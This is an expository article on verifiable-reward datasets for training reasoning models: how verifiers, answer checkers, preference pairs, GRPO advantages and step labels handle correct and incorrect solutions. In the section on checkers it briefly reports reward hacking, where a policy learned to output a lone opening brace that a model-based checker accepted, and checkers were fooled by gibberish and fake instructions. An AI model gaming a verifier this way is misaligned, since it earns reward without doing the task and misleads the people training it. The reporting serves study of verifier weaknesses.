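# Verifiable-reward datasets in mathematics, theorem proving and constraint satisfaction: how correct and incorrect solutions are paired

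## What a verifiable-reward dataset contains

A verifiable-reward dataset is a collection of problems that a language model can practise on, each with a program that checks attempted solutions. Some datasets contain only the problems and the checking programs, while others also include attempts labelled correct or incorrect. Developers use these datasets mainly to train models to reason in mathematics, programming and logic, where a correct answer may be hard to find but easy to check.

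Verifiable-reward datasets are used most in reinforcement learning. The model being trained, called the policy, makes attempts, each attempt receives a numerical reward, and an update to the model's parameters makes high-reward attempts more likely. In earlier practice, the reward came from a second model that predicted what human raters would prefer. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on an openly released family of models, replaced this second model with a checking program and named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The Chinese company DeepSeek then popularized the approach with *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), and most open reasoning models now depend on it, according to Gupta and Joshi (2026) in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty checks.

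### Problems, solutions and verifiers

Simon, Eble and Radons (2026), in *Learning to Plan by Looking Back*, give definitions general enough for any domain. Take a set X of problems and a set Y of candidate solutions. A candidate need only have the right form: a worked answer, a proof script, a list of colours. The relation R ⊆ X × Y contains the pair (x, y) when y is a valid solution of x. A problem can have no valid solution, exactly one, or several. The verifier is a procedure

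Verify: X × Y → {0, 1}

which, in the ideal case, always halts and returns 1 exactly when (x, y) is in R. In RLVR its output is the reward, up to a scale factor (*Tulu 3* set the reward at 10 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise).

Real verifiers try to decide R but may not always succeed. Lean, a proof assistant, comes about as close to the ideal as any of them. People write statements and proofs in a formal language, and a small trusted program called the kernel checks them. Even Lean never finishes running on some inputs. Simon and colleagues suggest a time limit as a practical fallback, with a timeout counting as a rejection, so a correct but slow proof can be rejected.

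A false negative is a correct solution that the verifier rejects, and a false positive is an incorrect solution that it accepts. Gupta and Joshi define the false-positive rate as the probability of acceptance given that the solution is incorrect, and the false-negative rate as the probability of rejection given that it is correct. A low false-positive rate is easy to misread, because most accepted solutions can still be wrong. Suppose a policy gets 2% of its attempts at a hard problem right, and the verifier accepts all of the correct solutions and 5% of the incorrect ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, it accepts 20 correct solutions and 49 incorrect ones, so about 70% of the accepted solutions are wrong.

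### Why code came first, and what replaces the tests

Programs are easy to check because a computer can run them. Contest platforms such as Codeforces run each submission on hidden test cases and compare its output with the expected output, so problems, tests and many correct and incorrect programs were already available. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) collected them into the CodeContests dataset, which has 13,328 training problems and an average of 493 C++ submissions per problem, 27% of them correct.

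Five months earlier, however, *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) had already labelled model-written solutions by their final answers. Code was first only in having a ready-made way to check solutions. *Tulu 3* describes RLVR as a simpler form of reinforcement learning from the results of running programs.

Tests cover only some of the possible inputs, so some incorrect programs pass as false positives. The AlphaCode researchers took 50 problems that one of their models had apparently solved and read one accepted program for each. With about 12 tests per problem, 62% of those programs were wrong. With about 204 tests per problem, and after the removal of thinly tested problems, 4% were wrong. (These are shares of accepted programs, unlike Gupta and Joshi's rate, and the model had a million attempts per problem, which gave it many chances to produce a wrong program that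 passed.) The researchers made the extra tests by altering existing inputs, and kept a new test only if 30 correct programs all gave the same output on it. For *DeepSeek-R1*, the developers used correct submissions to remove invalid tests, then selected tests that exposed flaws in incorrect submissions. Stored incorrect solutions can therefore help to build a verifier, even if no model is trained on them.

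For mathematics problems with a final answer, the dataset stores a reference answer instead of tests. An answer checker extracts the last result from the model's text, often from a box that the instructions require, and tests whether it equals the reference. It does not check anything before that result.

A formal proof needs neither tests nor a reference answer, because the proof assistant's kernel checks the proof itself. The dataset's builders still have to block ways around this check in Lean, such as the command `sorry`, which stands in for a missing proof. No such program exists for ordinary written proofs, so a human or a second language model has to judge them.

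A verifier for a constraint problem checks solutions against the constraints. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2026) verifies a Sudoku grid against the rules rather than a stored grid, since a puzzle may have many solutions. *RESYN* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach more generally, storing each problem as a question with a verifier, whereas older datasets store a question with an answer. Checking does not always take less computation than solving. In one *RESYN* example, finding the minimum-cost path through a grid of numbers, the verifier computes the minimum cost from scratch and compares it with the model's number.

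Three tiny problems show the differences.

| Problem | Correct solution | Incorrect solution | What the verifier does |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is 17 + 26? | 7 + 6 = 13, write 3, carry 1; 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. Answer: 43 | 7 + 6 = 13, write 3; 1 + 2 = 3. Answer: 33 | Compares the final number with the reference answer, 43 |
| `theorem swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a` | `:= Nat.add_comm a b` | `:= rfl` | Runs Lean on the statement and proof |
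| Colour the corners A, B, C of a triangle red, green or blue so that joined corners differ | A red, B green, C blue | A red, B green, C red | Compares the two colours on each of the three edges |

The incorrect Lean proof is a natural mistake. `rfl` proves an equation when both sides compute to the same thing, so it works for 2 + 3 = 3 + 2, but with unknown a and b there is nothing to compute. The library theorem `Nat.add_comm` states exactly what the problem requires.

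With three colours, the triangle has 27 possible colourings, of which 6 are valid. A checker that compared attempts with one stored colouring would reject the other five valid ones. With two colours, none of the 8 possible colourings is valid.

The sum is open to errors in both directions, although it looks the safest of the three. A checker that expects digits may reject "forty-three", and answer checkers differ considerably in which equivalent forms they accept. A solution can also reach 43 through two mistakes, dropping the carry and then adding 1 and 2 to get 4. Accepting that solution is a false positive only if R was meant to require valid reasoning as well as the right answer. Gupta and Joshi point out that this is the designer's choice, and it varies between datasets.

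### The forms a dataset takes

The simplest datasets contain problems and verifiers but no stored solutions. The *Tulu 3* collection has 29,946 prompts: 7,473 from GSM8K (school word problems), 7,500 from MATH (harder mathematics) and 14,973 instructions with constraints that a program can test. The GSM8K and MATH prompts come with reference answers. A dataset by He and colleagues has about 16,000 problems generated by 418 small programs that also check attempts. Zeng and colleagues wrote 400 such environments by hand, which can keep producing new problems throughout training. RLVR can use this material as it is, but other kinds of training need someone to collect solutions first.

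The simplest way to store those solutions is with outcome labels, one label for each whole solution, usually on the strength of its final answer. *V-STaR* (2024) writes an entry as a triple of problem, solution and a binary label. Such triples can train an outcome reward model, a language model that estimates the probability that a solution is correct. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* sampled 100 solutions per training problem for this purpose. At test time, with no reference answer to consult, the system sampled another 100, ranked them with the trained model and returned the top one. (That paper uses "verifier" for the trained model, which is a verifier too, only a statistical one.)

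Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce given text token by token, so it needs only the correct solutions, and developers discard the incorrect ones. *DeepSeek-R1* sampled several responses per prompt and kept the correct ones, which left about 600,000 reasoning examples.

A preference pair keeps one of each: a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem. *MDPO* (2025) builds pairs in the usual way for mathematics. It samples several solutions, prefers one with the correct final answer, rejects one with an incorrect answer, and selects questions on which the model produced both. The standard training method for pairs is direct preference optimisation (DPO). Write y⁺ for the preferred solution and y⁻ for the rejected one, and let d(y) = log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) measure how much more likely the policy π now makes y than a frozen starting model π_ref does. DPO minimises

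−log σ(β[d(y⁺) − d(y⁻)])

where σ is the logistic function and β sets the strength of the preference. The loss falls as d(y⁺) pulls ahead of d(y⁻), which can happen because the preferred solution became more likely or because the rejected one became less so.

The rejected solution in a pair can have the right answer. *Sequent-Prover* (Ganguly, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains models to translate questions into logic and query Z3, a program that checks whether a set of formal constraints can all hold at once. It grades attempts as Gold if they have the right answer and a meaningful solver run to support it, Silver if they have the right answer but weak formal support, and Rejected otherwise. Fine-tuning uses only Gold attempts, while each DPO pair matches a Gold attempt with a Silver or Rejected one. Here R requires more than a correct answer, and the Silver attempts serve as hard negative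 examples.

Step labels locate the error inside a solution. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes the usual record for a solution of T steps as a single number, the position of the first erroneous step, or T + 1 if there is no error. Labels stop at the first error because it becomes unclear what "correct" means for a step that builds on a mistake. These records train process reward models, which score a solution step by step. The best-known collection is PRM800K, released with *Let's Verify Step by Step*, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. Some researchers also use "process reward model" for a model that estimates the chance that a partial solution will eventually reach the right answer, which would give a low score to a step that is correct but unpromising.

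Finally, a dataset can store a failed attempt with its repair. Wang, Chess and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback*, started with 39,492 Lean proofs that compile and altered them in controlled ways to produce 260,125 that do not. One method swaps a cited theorem for a related one. For example, the proof in the table could be changed to cite `Nat.mul_comm`, the corresponding fact about multiplication. Each entry holds the broken proof, Lean's error message, the goal that was open at that point, the working proof and an explanation in words. The model is trained by ordinary supervised fine-tuning, with the incorrect proof as part of the input and the correction as the output.

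### How RLVR makes its own correct and incorrect solutions

A dataset of bare problems and verifiers contains no incorrect solutions, yet RLVR trains on them all the same. The arithmetic of its most common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), shows how. For each problem the policy samples a group of G attempts, the verifier gives them rewards r₁, …, r_G, and each attempt receives an advantage:

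A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

The update makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, while limiting how far the policy can move. *Tulu 3* used an older algorithm, PPO, which needs a second network to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's mean reward as the estimate instead.

Suppose the policy makes eight attempts and two are correct, so the rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25. The variance is (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²)/8 = 0.1875, and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each incorrect one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero.

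*Token Hidden Reward* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) gives the general form for rewards of 0 and 1. If a fraction q of the group is correct, each correct attempt has an advantage of √((1−q)/q) and each incorrect one has −√(q/(1−q)). The rarer outcome carries more weight per attempt, so a single success in eight gets +2.65 and a single failure in eight gets −2.65. If all eight attempts get the same reward, the numerators are zero and the group provides no training signal. The exact values also depend on how the standard deviation is calculated, as *OR Else* (2026) observes. With two successes in eight, dividing by eight gives advantages of +1.73 and −0.58, while dividing by seven gives +1.62 and −0.54.

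When an attempt gets a single reward, all its tokens share the same advantage, whether they belong to good or bad steps. When each step gets its own reward, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the advantage as the sum of the normalised rewards for the steps that follow.

Groups of graded attempts are closely related to preference pairs. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) proves that, for rewards of 0 and 1, GRPO's main objective equals the average score of the correct attempts minus the average score of the incorrect ones, times √(p(1−p)), where the pass rate p is the share of attempts that are correct. (An attempt's score measures how much more likely the policy has become to write it, with a cap.) This difference of averages equals the average difference over all pairs of one correct and one incorrect attempt,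 so the group of eight, with two correct attempts and six incorrect ones, amounts to twelve equally weighted pairs. A nearly correct attempt therefore counts as much as gibberish, which the paper describes as a defect.

These pairs come from the policy itself rather than a stored dataset, so they change as the policy changes. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, likewise describes GRPO as a contrast between samples from the policy's previous version. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the model trained purely by reinforcement learning made 16 attempts at each of 32 problems per step for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. Only the verifier separated the correct attempts from the incorrect ones. Mroueh shows that, in an idealised setting, GRPO raises the policy's success rate above its starting level. Gupta and Joshi point out that an analysis of this kind holds for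 any reward of 0 or 1, so GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives.

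## Final answers in mathematics: deciding when two answers are the same

When only the final answer counts, the reward depends on whether the model's answer is equivalent to the reference answer. A program that only compares characters will wrongly reject 0.5 when the reference answer is 1/2, or 45° when it is π/4.

### From a worked solution to a verdict

An answer checker extracts the final answer from a model's solution, normalises it and compares it with the reference answer. Suppose the reference is `\frac{1}{2}` and the solution ends with `\dfrac{1}{2}` in a box. In LaTeX, a typesetting language, both commands produce one half, but `\dfrac` sets it in larger type. The checker extracts the contents of the box, deletes whatever affects only the appearance, such as extra spaces, and replaces `\dfrac` with `\frac`. The two answers then match as text. Some checkers compare only text. Others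 go on to compare numbers, allowing for rounding, and then symbolic expressions, by subtracting one from the other and trying to simplify the difference to zero. This can show that (x + 1)² equals x² + 2x + 1.

A checker can accept a wrong answer if it extracts the final answer carelessly. Suppose the reference is 12, and a solution begins "A year has 12 months" and ends "Final answer: 15". A checker that takes the first number will accept it. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) built a deliberately faulty checker of this kind and tested it on 120 wrong attempts designed to expose such faults. It accepted 100 of them. When Ray changed it to require a marked final answer, 28 still passed, and after he also tightened the numerical tolerance, none did.

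Ray also tested two working checkers on 100 attempts, 40 of them correct. Math-Verify, an open-source checker from the company Hugging Face, accepted all 40, along with ten attempts that mentioned the right value without marking it as the final answer. Ray counts these ten as false positives, though a designer with a looser standard might not. A stricter checker built on SymPy, a Python library for algebra, accepted only the 40 correct attempts. It could parse only 76 of the 100 attempts, while Math-Verify could parse 90. The 24 attempts it couldn't parse were all wrong, so these failures caused no false negatives, but a correct answer in one of those formats would have been rejected.

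Normalisation can erase real differences between answers as well as harmless ones. Deleting commas and spaces turns 1,234 into 1234, as intended, but it also turns the list 1, 2 into 12. Deleting units lets "5 cm" match a reference of 5, and lets 3 minutes match 3 hours.

The pairs below should normally match. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the unreduced fraction as an example of a false negative. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports the angle and the counting formula among correct answers that rule-based checkers rejected.

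| Reference answer | Model's answer | What the checker must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.5 | Convert both to numbers |
| 1/3 | 12/36 | Reduce the fraction |
| {1, 2} | {2, 1} | Ignore order, because this is a set |
| (1, 2) | 1 < x < 2 | Read the brackets as an interval |
| 3 hours | 180 minutes | Convert units |
| π/4 | 45° | Convert units, knowing that the question asks for an angle |
| C with subscript n and superscript 4 | n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24 | Know that the notation means the number of ways to choose 4 things from n |
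| 1/2 | 1/2. | Remove the full stop |

Whether two answers are the same can depend on the question. The expression (1, 2) may be an interval or a point, and 12/36 is wrong if the question asks for a fraction in lowest terms.

### An audit with rewritten answers

Measuring how often a checker rejects correct answers normally requires a human or a stronger model to judge the answers first. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) avoided this by rewriting reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, so any rejection is a false negative. Rewrites that do change the meaning, such as adding 1, expose false positives in the same way.

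Xin used 43 kinds of rewrite on 4,990 answers. GSM8K, MATH and Big-Math, a collection of about 250,000 problems assembled for reinforcement learning, supplied 2,990 of them. Xin created the other 2,000 because sets and intervals account for only 0.1% of the answers in those datasets. Four checkers produced 307,420 verdicts in total. Xin scored each checker only on the kinds of rewrite it is supposed to handle, so that a program written to compare bare answers would not be penalized for rejecting a boxed one.

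| Checker | Meaning-preserving rewrites scored | Accepted | Returned a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text comparison after normalisation, from the DeepSeek-Math project | 28,570 | 95.2% | 100% |
| Cascade of text, number and SymPy comparisons | 31,266 | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify reading LaTeX (its default) | 31,266 | 79.9% | 100% |
| Math-Verify reading plain expressions | 22,953 | 53.8% | 100% |

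The second column shows that the inputs were not identical, although Xin describes them that way. The text comparison led because its score excluded sets and unreduced fractions, all of which it rejected. Xin's counts imply that, over all 31,266 rewrites, the text comparison and the cascade each accepted about 87%, while Math-Verify reading plain expressions accepted about 42%. Without the made-up answers, the scores in the table become 87.8%, 88.3%, 84.1% and 57.5%, which puts the cascade narrowly first. The scores vary widely on any of these counts. The two Math-Verify configurations gave different results on 49.9% of the rewrites, so a benchmark score can depend heavily on a setting that researchers rarely report.

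Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of Math-Verify's failures in its default configuration and 74.1% in the other. For example, both configurations accepted `\frac{1}{2}` but rejected it when a full stop or a new line followed. Hugging Face had earlier blamed LaTeX parsing when a standard checker accepted only about 94% of its own reference answers, but Xin argues that simple text cleaning matters more.

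The 93.0% partly reflects the make-up of the test, because about half of the rewrites changed only whitespace or punctuation. The default configuration rejected 37.2% of these 15,704 rewrites and a similar share of the rewritten sets (37.5%), but there were only 634 sets. The audit did not measure how often models write a stray full stop inside an answer in practice. Still, the fault is easy to fix, and the default configuration accepted about 97% of the rewrites outside this category.

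The cascade never rejected a correct rewrite. All its failures were crashes on text it could not parse, including every set and every unreduced fraction. A training run that gives no reward in either case treats a crash like a rejection, but a programmer has to fix them differently. Crashes also distort false-positive rates. A checker that crashed on every wrong answer would have a false-positive rate of zero without comparing anything, so Xin calculates error rates only from the verdicts a checker returned.

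When Xin changed numerical answers by one, the other three checkers rejected all the altered answers, but the cascade rejected every one with a reference answer below 10,000 and accepted every one at or above it. Its overall false-positive rate on this test, 16.0%, does not show this threshold.

The cause is a relative tolerance of 0.0001. Write b for the reference answer and a for the model's answer, and measure the tolerance against b. The checker accepts when

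|a − b| ≤ 0.0001 × |b|

If a is off by one, the left side is 1, so the answer passes when |b| is at least 10,000. For a reference of 10,000, the allowance is exactly 1, and 10,001 passes. There are 8! = 40,320 ways to arrange eight books on a shelf. The allowance for that answer is 4.032, so eight wrong integers pass, four on each side. For a reference of one million, 200 wrong integers pass. A relative tolerance suits measured or rounded quantities. In a counting problem, an answer that is off by one often means the solver forgot a case, and comparing integers exactly would catch it.

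Some training runs use a much looser tolerance. Rastogi, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Aryabhata 2*, trained a model for Indian university entrance examinations and accepted a numerical answer when

|a − b| ≤ max(0.01 × max(|a|, |b|), 0.01)

This formula accepts 101 when the reference answer is 100. The fixed minimum tolerance of 0.01 is worse for physics, where correct answers can be tiny. If the reference is the charge of a proton in coulombs, about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹, both 0 and 0.005 pass.

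### Rules and models compared

*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested a rule-based checker on answers that a model had produced, rather than on rewritten reference answers, which do not show how often such a checker fails in practice. A model with 7 billion parameters made four attempts at each Big-Math problem, and the researchers collected 226,000 attempts that had a boxed answer but that the checker had rejected. Two language models compared each answer with the reference, and both marked 87,000 of the attempts, or 38.5%, as correct. The researchers read 200 of these and agreed with 199. The most common cause of the mistaken rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and then notation, such as an inequality where the reference had an interval.

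The 38.5% is a share of the rejected attempts, and the checker's false-negative rate is much lower. Four attempts at about 250,000 problems make a million. If the checker correctly accepted nearly all of the other 774,000, it rejected 87,000 out of 861,000 correct attempts, or about 10%. (The true rate is somewhat higher if many of the other attempts had no boxed answer.)

Other measurements are similar. Gupta and Joshi report that Cai and colleagues found 10.4% false negatives and no false positives when they tested a rule-based checker on MATH-500, a set of 500 test problems. Huang and colleagues tested three rule-based checkers on a strong open model's attempts at problems from four training datasets. GPT-4o labelled the attempts, and on a sample of 1,000 its labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators. About 99% or more of the attempts that the checkers accepted were correct.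 The checkers recognised between 78% and 95% of the correct attempts, depending on the checker and the dataset.

The checkers missed correct attempts more often when the models were stronger, which Huang and colleagues attribute to complex problems that only those models can solve. This is a problem for training, which is meant to make the policy stronger. On a dataset of general science questions, where answers vary more in form, the same checkers recognised only 35% to 58% of the correct attempts.

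A language model used as a checker can read ordinary words and convert degrees to radians, but it also makes mistakes that rule-based checkers do not. Gupta and Joshi report that on MATH-500, the model-based checker in Cai and colleagues' study rejected 16.2% of correct answers (false negatives) and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones (false positives). Suppose a policy gets half of 1,000 attempts right. The rule-based checker would accept 448 correct attempts and no wrong ones. The model would accept 419 correct attempts and 168 wrong ones, so more than a quarter of the rewards would go to wrong answers.

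Models do much better against rule-based checkers when the answers are complicated. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) studied answers in the form of equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices and piecewise functions. They gathered 168 cases in which the rule-based Math-Verify and OpenAI's o3 model gave opposite verdicts, and human labels showed that o3 was right in 94.05% of them. The sample leaves out every case in which both checkers made the same mistake, so this figure doesn't measure o3's overall accuracy. The result fits the others if rules are enough for most numbers but a matrix of formulas needs a strong model.

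A model can also err by rejecting correct solutions. Gupta and Joshi cite a trained reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, that rejected 39.2% of correct solutions in one test but accepted only 2.0% of wrong ones.

### Hybrid and trained checkers

A hybrid checker applies rules first, then uses a model to check only the answers they reject. It rejects a correct answer only if both the rules and the model reject it, but it accepts a wrong answer if either accepts it. With the MATH-500 rates above, the false-positive rate would therefore stay at 33.6%. The false-negative rate would fall to 0.104 × 0.162, or about 1.7%, if the two checkers' errors were independent. They probably are not, since a correct answer that the rules reject is likely to be harder for a model too. A low false-positive rate is therefore the most important requirement for a model in this role.

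Training a model specifically to compare answers helps. Huang and colleagues tested several on attempts that Math-Verify had not accepted.

| Model | Correct attempts recognised | Accepted attempts that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, a general model | 51% | 84% |
| xVerify, 3 billion parameters | 78% | 90% |
| general-verifier, 1.5 billion parameters | 86% | 90% |

On Skywork-OR1, the dataset where rules did worst, adding general-verifier to Math-Verify raised the share of correct attempts that were accepted from 87.7% to 97.6%. The share of accepted attempts that were correct fell from 98.8% to 98.0%.

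Xu and colleagues built TinyV, a 1.5-billion-parameter model for the same role, and trained it on 159,000 examples, half labelled correct and half incorrect. Some of the correct ones came from a larger model prompted to express answers in unusual but equivalent forms. TinyV takes the problem, the reference and the model's answer as input, and outputs only "True" or "False". It adds about 6% to the cost of training. A version that wrote out an analysis first was too slow to be practical. Gupta and Joshi note that TinyV's own false-positive rate, the most important number for a checker of this kind, is unreported.

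Researchers have also built benchmarks to compare checkers, including two unrelated ones called VerifyBench. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, one shows that specialised checkers are more accurate than general models but miss valid variants of an answer. On the other's hard items, accuracy drops by about 20 points for general models and about 8 for the best systems.

A checker that does well on ordinary answers can still fail on strange ones. Huang and colleagues took 471 problems and replaced the answers with stray symbols, gibberish, fake instructions and other text that answers nothing. They report six kinds of text in detail. General-verifier accepted the most successful kind 28.5% of the time, while xVerify accepted none of the six more than 1.1% of the time. Huang and colleagues suggest that general-verifier is more vulnerable because it writes out its reasoning before the verdict,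 whereas xVerify gives the verdict directly. A policy can learn to exploit such errors during training. In one of their runs, it learned to output a lone opening brace, which the checker accepted.

### Wrong reference answers

Even a perfect comparison gives the wrong verdict when the reference answer is wrong. The checker then rejects every correct attempt and rewards any attempt that repeats the reference's mistake. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that collected a model's answers that had been marked wrong, to use as deliberately bad labels, and found that 16.4% of them were correct. In those cases, either the reference was incomplete or the comparison had failed.

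Dataset builders can look for wrong answer keys by checking where capable models disagree with them. Rastogi and colleagues did this for the question banks of PhysicsWallah, an Indian education company. Removing malformed questions left 1.36 million in physics, chemistry, mathematics and general reasoning. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, solved each question, and a second model judged whether its final answer matched the key. About 80% of the questions matched on the first attempt. The others got four new attempts, and one match was enough to keep a question. This recovered another 8% of the total, and a final round of 16 attempts recovered 4% more. The researchers discarded the remaining 110,000 or so questions.

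A question could thus get up to 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 attempts. Let m be the chance that one attempt matches the key. The question survives with probability

1 − (1 − m)²¹

| Chance that one attempt matches the key (m) | Chance that the question survives |
|---|---|
| 1% | 19% |
| 5% | 66% |
| 10% | 89% |
| 25% | 99.8% |

TheProcedure cannot distinguish a right key, for which m is the model's success rate on the question, from a wrong key, for which m is the rate at which the model makes the same mistake. It removes a key with a random misprint, because the model will almost never produce that number. It tends to keep a key that records a tempting mistake, such as a dropped sign or a forgotten case, even if the model makes that mistake only one time in ten. It gives little protection against wrong keys on multiple-choice questions when the model has to guess, since a guess among four options matches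 any key a quarter of the time. Any mistaken match by the judging model also makes the question more likely to be kept.

The questions with correct keys that the procedure discards are the hardest ones. If the model solves a question 1% of the time, the procedure has a four in five chance of discarding it.

Wrong keys that survive are likely to end up among the difficult questions. Rastogi and colleagues class a question as challenging if four out of four attempts fail, and keep challenging questions for the last phase of training. If a model matches a wrong key 5% of the time, all four attempts fail with probability 0.95⁴, or 81%. Looking at what the other attempts say would catch many of these. When 15 of 16 attempts give 42 and one gives the key's 41, the key deserves a human check, but a rule that accepts any match keeps it without question. (The majority should not simply replace the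 key, because on a hard problem most attempts can share the same mistake.)

### Problems selected or rewritten for easy comparison

Builders can also avoid difficult comparisons by filtering or rewriting the problems. Big-Math's builders kept open-ended problems with a single closed-form answer, which rules out proofs, and rewrote about 47,000 multiple-choice questions as open-ended ones. The dataset released in 2025 with DAPO, an open reinforcement learning system, has only integer answers. When an original answer had a form such as (a + √b)/c, a language model changed the question to ask for a + b + c.

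This makes the comparison trivial, but it can introduce new errors. Suppose the original answer is (3 + √5)/2, so the new answer is 3 + 5 + 2 = 10. A solver who wrongly finds (5 + √3)/2 also gets 10. Another solver writes the correct answer as (6 + √20)/4 and gets 30. The rewritten question has to specify the form of the expression precisely enough to prevent this second error.

Removing the options from a multiple-choice question prevents lucky guesses but changes what the question tests. Aggarwal and colleagues removed them from the mathematics and engineering questions in SuperGPQA whose answers are mathematical objects. o3's score fell from 69.1% to 62.9%, and the score of Qwen3-235B, a large open model, fell from 69.3% to 55.6%. In one example, Qwen3-235B had worked backwards from the options, and without them it made false assumptions and missed a valid case. Aggarwal and colleagues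 also exclude questions with several parts from their own benchmark, partly to avoid the problem of partial credit when a solution gets only one part right.

Selecting problems this way narrows what models practise on. Aggarwal and colleagues examined seven widely used training datasets and found that the answers were mostly numbers, option letters and short phrases. Xu and colleagues trained the same model, with the same rule-based checker, on two sets of 5,000 problems. One set had easily compared answers, and the other contained Big-Math problems whose answers had caused false negatives. On a test of 250 problems with awkward answers, the model scored 53.0% after training on the first set and 58.6% after training on the second. On MATH, the scores were almost equal, at 72.6% and 72.4%. The two training sets came from different collections, so the form of the answers may not explain the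 whole gap.

Aggarwal and colleagues generated 248,000 problems whose answers are all equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices or piecewise functions, and used GPT-OSS-120B to check answers. Training on these problems also raised four models' scores by 7.5% to 17.5% on the 2024 AIME, a competition whose answers are all integers.

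## Mathematical reasoning and written proofs: when a correct answer is not a correct solution

An answer checker evaluates only a solution's final answer. Using its result to label the whole solution assumes that a correct answer implies correct reasoning. Suppose a problem gives 2x + 8 = 2 and 3 − y = 7, and asks for xy. The correct values are x = −3 and y = −4, but a solution that gets both signs wrong still reaches the correct answer, 12.

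| Step | Sound solution | Flawed solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2x = 2 − 8 = −6, so x = −3 | 2x = 8 − 2 = 6, so x = 3 |
| 2 | y = 3 − 7 = −4 | y = 7 − 3 = 4 |
| 3 | xy = (−3) × (−4) = 12 | xy = 3 × 4 = 12 |

The flawed solution has a sign error in each of its first two steps, and the errors cancel when the two values are multiplied. An answer checker accepts both solutions, so training with GRPO makes the sign errors more likely too. If the question had asked for x + y, the flawed method would have given 7 instead of −7.

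A solution can also reach the right answer despite an error that no second error cancels. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) sorts the flawed right-answer solutions of a small Qwen model into four kinds. In the simplest, the error doesn't affect the answer. For example, the model finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for |x|. In another, the model skips a check that happens not to matter, such as whether an expression it divides by can be zero. In the third, it uses an unsound method that works for the given numbers, as when someone cancels the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4. In the last, which the paper calls miracle steps, the model reasons confusedly and then suddenly writes the correct value, in one case x = 1003, with nothing to support it.

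### How often it happens

For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected solutions from twelve open models and asked people with doctoral-level training in mathematics to find the first wrong step, if any, in each. Among solutions with the right final answer, the share with a wrong step rose steeply as the problems got harder.

| Problems, easiest first | Right-answer solutions | With a wrong step |
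|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 200 | 7 (3.5%) |
| MATH | 500 | 94 (18.8%) |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 161 (32.2%) |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad level) | 500 | 259 (51.8%) |

The share of correct answers reached through flawed reasoning would rise with problem difficulty even if lucky answers stayed equally common. If a model solves 60% of easy problems soundly and gets another 2% right by luck, about 3% of its correct answers have flawed reasoning. If it solves only 3% of hard problems soundly and still gets another 2% right by luck, the share is 40%.

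These percentages depend on how Zheng and colleagues built the benchmark. They balanced the sample so that neither the weakest nor the strongest models dominated, and they counted a missing justification as an error. Up to five annotators checked each solution, and the roughly 30% on which no three agreed were dropped. The models date from 2024 and are far weaker than today's.

In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (September 2026), Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues tested much stronger models, but on physics. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each attempted 79 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard problems. Of the 237 solutions, 154 reached the right answer, and 24 of those (16%) contained a false step.

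The 16% isn't directly comparable with the ProcessBench figures, because Yeadon and colleagues did not count an incomplete justification as an error. The labels are also somewhat uncertain. Physicists and language models reviewed the solutions separately and agreed 79% of the time on whether a solution contained an error. The lead author settled 16 of the 24 labels.

A different ratio, the share of flawed solutions that reach the right answer, shows how many of them a filter on final answers would accept. In the physics study, 24 of the 107 solutions containing an error (22%) had the right answer. In *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about supplied texts, 49.5% of the solutions with an unfaithful step reached the right answer.

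### Step labels from people

Catching such errors requires labels on individual steps. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first negative step. Neutral steps are technically valid but misleading or unhelpful. The dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. One model fine-tuned from GPT-4 wrote all the solutions.

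Labelling obvious mistakes provides little information, so the researchers selected "convincing" solutions, which their current reward model rated highly despite a wrong final answer. The reward model must have misjudged at least one step in each. In a simulation where a large reward model replaced the human labellers, this selection made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient. It also favours wrong answers, so it leaves out many of the flawed solutions that an answer checker accepts because their final answers are correct.

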